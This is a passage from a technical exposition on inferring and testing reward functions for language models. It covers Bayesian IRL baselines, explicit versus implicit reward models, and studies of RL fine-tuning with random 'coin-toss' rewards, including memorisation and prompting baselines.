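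Bayesian IRL, which *The Alignment Auditor* (2025) applies to language models, infers a distribution over rewards instead of a single reward. It starts from a prior, the distribution before any demonstrations. If the prior is the head's initialisation scheme, its draws are the random rewards of the null distribution. The demonstrations narrow this distribution in some directions and leave it unchanged in others. If they contain no information about a pair of responses, heads drawn from the updated distribution disagree about that pair as often as random heads do. Demonstrations from an aimless model also narrow the distribution, but around a reward that scores all responses equally, so narrowing alone doesn't show that a model has a goal.

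### Why nearly identical reward models generalise differently

An explicit reward model computes the reward with a linear head, while an implicit one uses β ln[π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] from the formula above and has no separate head. Developers can train both from the same language model, on the same preference pairs and with the same loss.

Implicit reward models need a different baseline. Before training, π and π_ref are identical, so the implicit reward is zero for every response and its accuracy is exactly 50%. The null distribution is therefore a single point, and almost any training moves the reward away from it. A more informative baseline is an implicit reward model trained on the same pairs, with the preferred response in each pair chosen at random.

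Razin and colleagues found that the two types generalise differently despite their similarity. They trained both types on a standard preference dataset, starting from six language models with one to eight billion parameters and using three seeds for each setup. Explicit models more often had the higher accuracy on new pairs from the same dataset and on pairs with paraphrased or translated responses. Implicit models did as well or better on mathematics and code.

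Their explanation is that implicit models rely more on the exact words. If only the head of an explicit model is trained, each step changes its weights by a multiple of h⁺ − h⁻, the difference between the hidden representations of the preferred and rejected responses. The reward of a response with representation h then changes in proportion to h · (h⁺ − h⁻), so a paraphrase of the preferred response with a similar representation gets a similar increase. In an implicit model, the reward of a response rises only if its particular tokens become more probable, so training on the preferred response may leave the reward of a paraphrase unchanged or even lower it.

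Razin and colleagues also tested whether implicit models do worse because they have to learn to generate good responses as well as recognise them. They trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a network once and return to the start. The implicit model ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, compared with 98.0% for the explicit one, but it couldn't generate a single correct route. To raise the reward of correct responses by δ, it only has to make them exp(δ/β) times as probable. If their initial probability is one in a trillion and δ/β is 2, they remain extremely unlikely. In GAIL, by contrast, the policy can perform the task but the reward is uninformative.

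A test on held-out pairs can overestimate how much of the demonstrator's goal a reward network has learned if all the pairs are worded like the training data. Testing both the learned and the random rewards on paraphrases and translations of the pairs would reveal the overestimate.

### Training on coin tosses

Relearning is harder to interpret for language models. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on mathematics problems with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. For each problem, GRPO samples a group of responses, subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. It then makes responses with above-average rewards more likely. Normally, correct answers get a reward of 1 and incorrect ones get 0, but they also tried much worse reward functions.

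Qwen2.5-Math-7B initially solved 49.4% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard test. Its accuracy then rose by:

| Reward | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| Agreement with the model's own most common answer | 27.1 |
| Agreement with an incorrect answer | 24.1 |
| Coin toss | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested format | 13.8 |

The other model families responded differently. OLMo2 models stayed roughly flat on uninformative rewards, and Llama models either stayed flat or got worse. Later studies found gains in these families too. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, used a Llama model that had already learned from a stronger reasoning model, and Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, trained OLMo-2 from checkpoints saved at different stages of its development. The results with random rewards were:

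| Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 49.4% | 70.8% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | MATH-500 | 65.6% | 76.6% |
| OLMo-2 7B, end of pretraining | New arithmetic problems | 2.5% | 6.8% |
| OLMo-2 7B, shortly afterwards | New arithmetic problems | 13.5% | 40.3% |

The OLMo-2 figures are averages over eight runs. In the last row, half of the runs ended between 59.0% and 77.5%, so the average describes few individual runs. Of the twelve checkpoints from that stage of training, this one had the largest average gain. Only three gained more than 10 points on average, and the worst lost 11.8. The Llama run reached 76.6% within 100 steps but collapsed around step 150.

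### Why random rewards can help

Shao and colleagues suggest that random rewards amplify habits the model already has. Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its answers, although it couldn't run any. Answers with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. Training on random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would explain about 10 points of the 21.4-point gain. Making the model start its answers with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15.0 points without any training, but lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's by 21.6 points.

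The researchers attribute the amplification to clipping, which limits how much GRPO can change a token's probability in one update. If the limit is a factor of 1.2, a token at 50% can rise to 60%, but one at 1% can rise only to 1.2%. This favours common behaviours even if the rewards are random. When they switched clipping off, the gains were no longer reliable.

Chen and colleagues dispute this. In their runs, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculate that the rest of the training signal is at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This size comparison isn't decisive, because the rest of the signal averages to zero when rewards are random, while a small bias in a constant direction can add up. Their experiments are stronger evidence, since accuracy often improved without clipping and sometimes fell with it.

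They explain this by arguing that random rewards do less damage to stronger models. For a group of G responses, n of them correct, they calculate an expected loss of n(G − n)/G compared with correct rewards. With 16 responses, this is 4 if 8 are correct and 1.75 if 14 are, but it is also 1.75 for a weak model with only 2 correct. This loss equals the entire signal that correct rewards would have provided, and random rewards provide none of it on average. The formula helps explain why strong models fluctuate less, but not why they improve.

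Memorised test problems may be another factor. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.60% of the MATH-500 problems from the first 60% of their text, compared with 3.80% for Llama3.1-8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that random rewards make Qwen models retrieve stored answers instead of reasoning. On AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, rewards not based on correct answers changed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

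Memorisation can't explain all the gains, because Mao and colleagues also saw them on newly generated problems. In their most controlled experiment, they took one OLMo-2 checkpoint from the end of pretraining and another from shortly afterwards, and trained both on the same responses with the same random rewards. With responses from the earlier checkpoint, the earlier model gained 0.6 points on average and the later one 4.5. With responses from the later checkpoint, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7. The starting model therefore matters as well as the responses it learns from. However, the 4.5-point average comes mostly from one of the 16 runs, which rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, while the other 15 gained only about 0.4 points on average.

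They also replaced the mathematics problems with random tokens. When the prompt still contained the instruction to solve a problem, accuracy in the best of 32 runs rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy stayed between 14.5% and 23%. They conclude that training can bring out abilities the model already has, as long as the prompt indicates the task.

### Relearning with a pretrained agent

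An agent's improvement therefore doesn't show that its reward is informative. The relative score used for relearning corrects for this if J_random comes from training the same language model on random rewards. In the Qwen experiment, rewarding agreement with an incorrect answer produced 83% of the gain from correct rewards, but its relative score is only 0.35 when gains are measured from the coin-toss result instead of the starting accuracy. The format reward raised accuracy by 13.8 points, but its relative score is about −1 because the coin-toss reward raised accuracy more.

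Coin tosses and random heads are different baselines. Mao and colleagues prove that a coin toss gives the model no information about which answers are correct, so it isolates the effect of the training procedure. But a coin toss can give the same response 1 on one occasion and 0 on another, so it isn't a reward function. A random head always gives the same response the same reward, so the model can learn to produce whatever the head scores highly, such as long answers. A researcher who has inferred a reward by IRL should compare it with both, using several random heads because their effects could vary widely.

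Prompting is also a useful baseline. The follow-up post *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that a meaningless prompt improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MATH-500 result by 19.4% over its default prompt, almost as much as training with coin-toss rewards. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat alternatives that need no training, such as including a few worked examples in the prompt, before anyone claims it improves reasoning.
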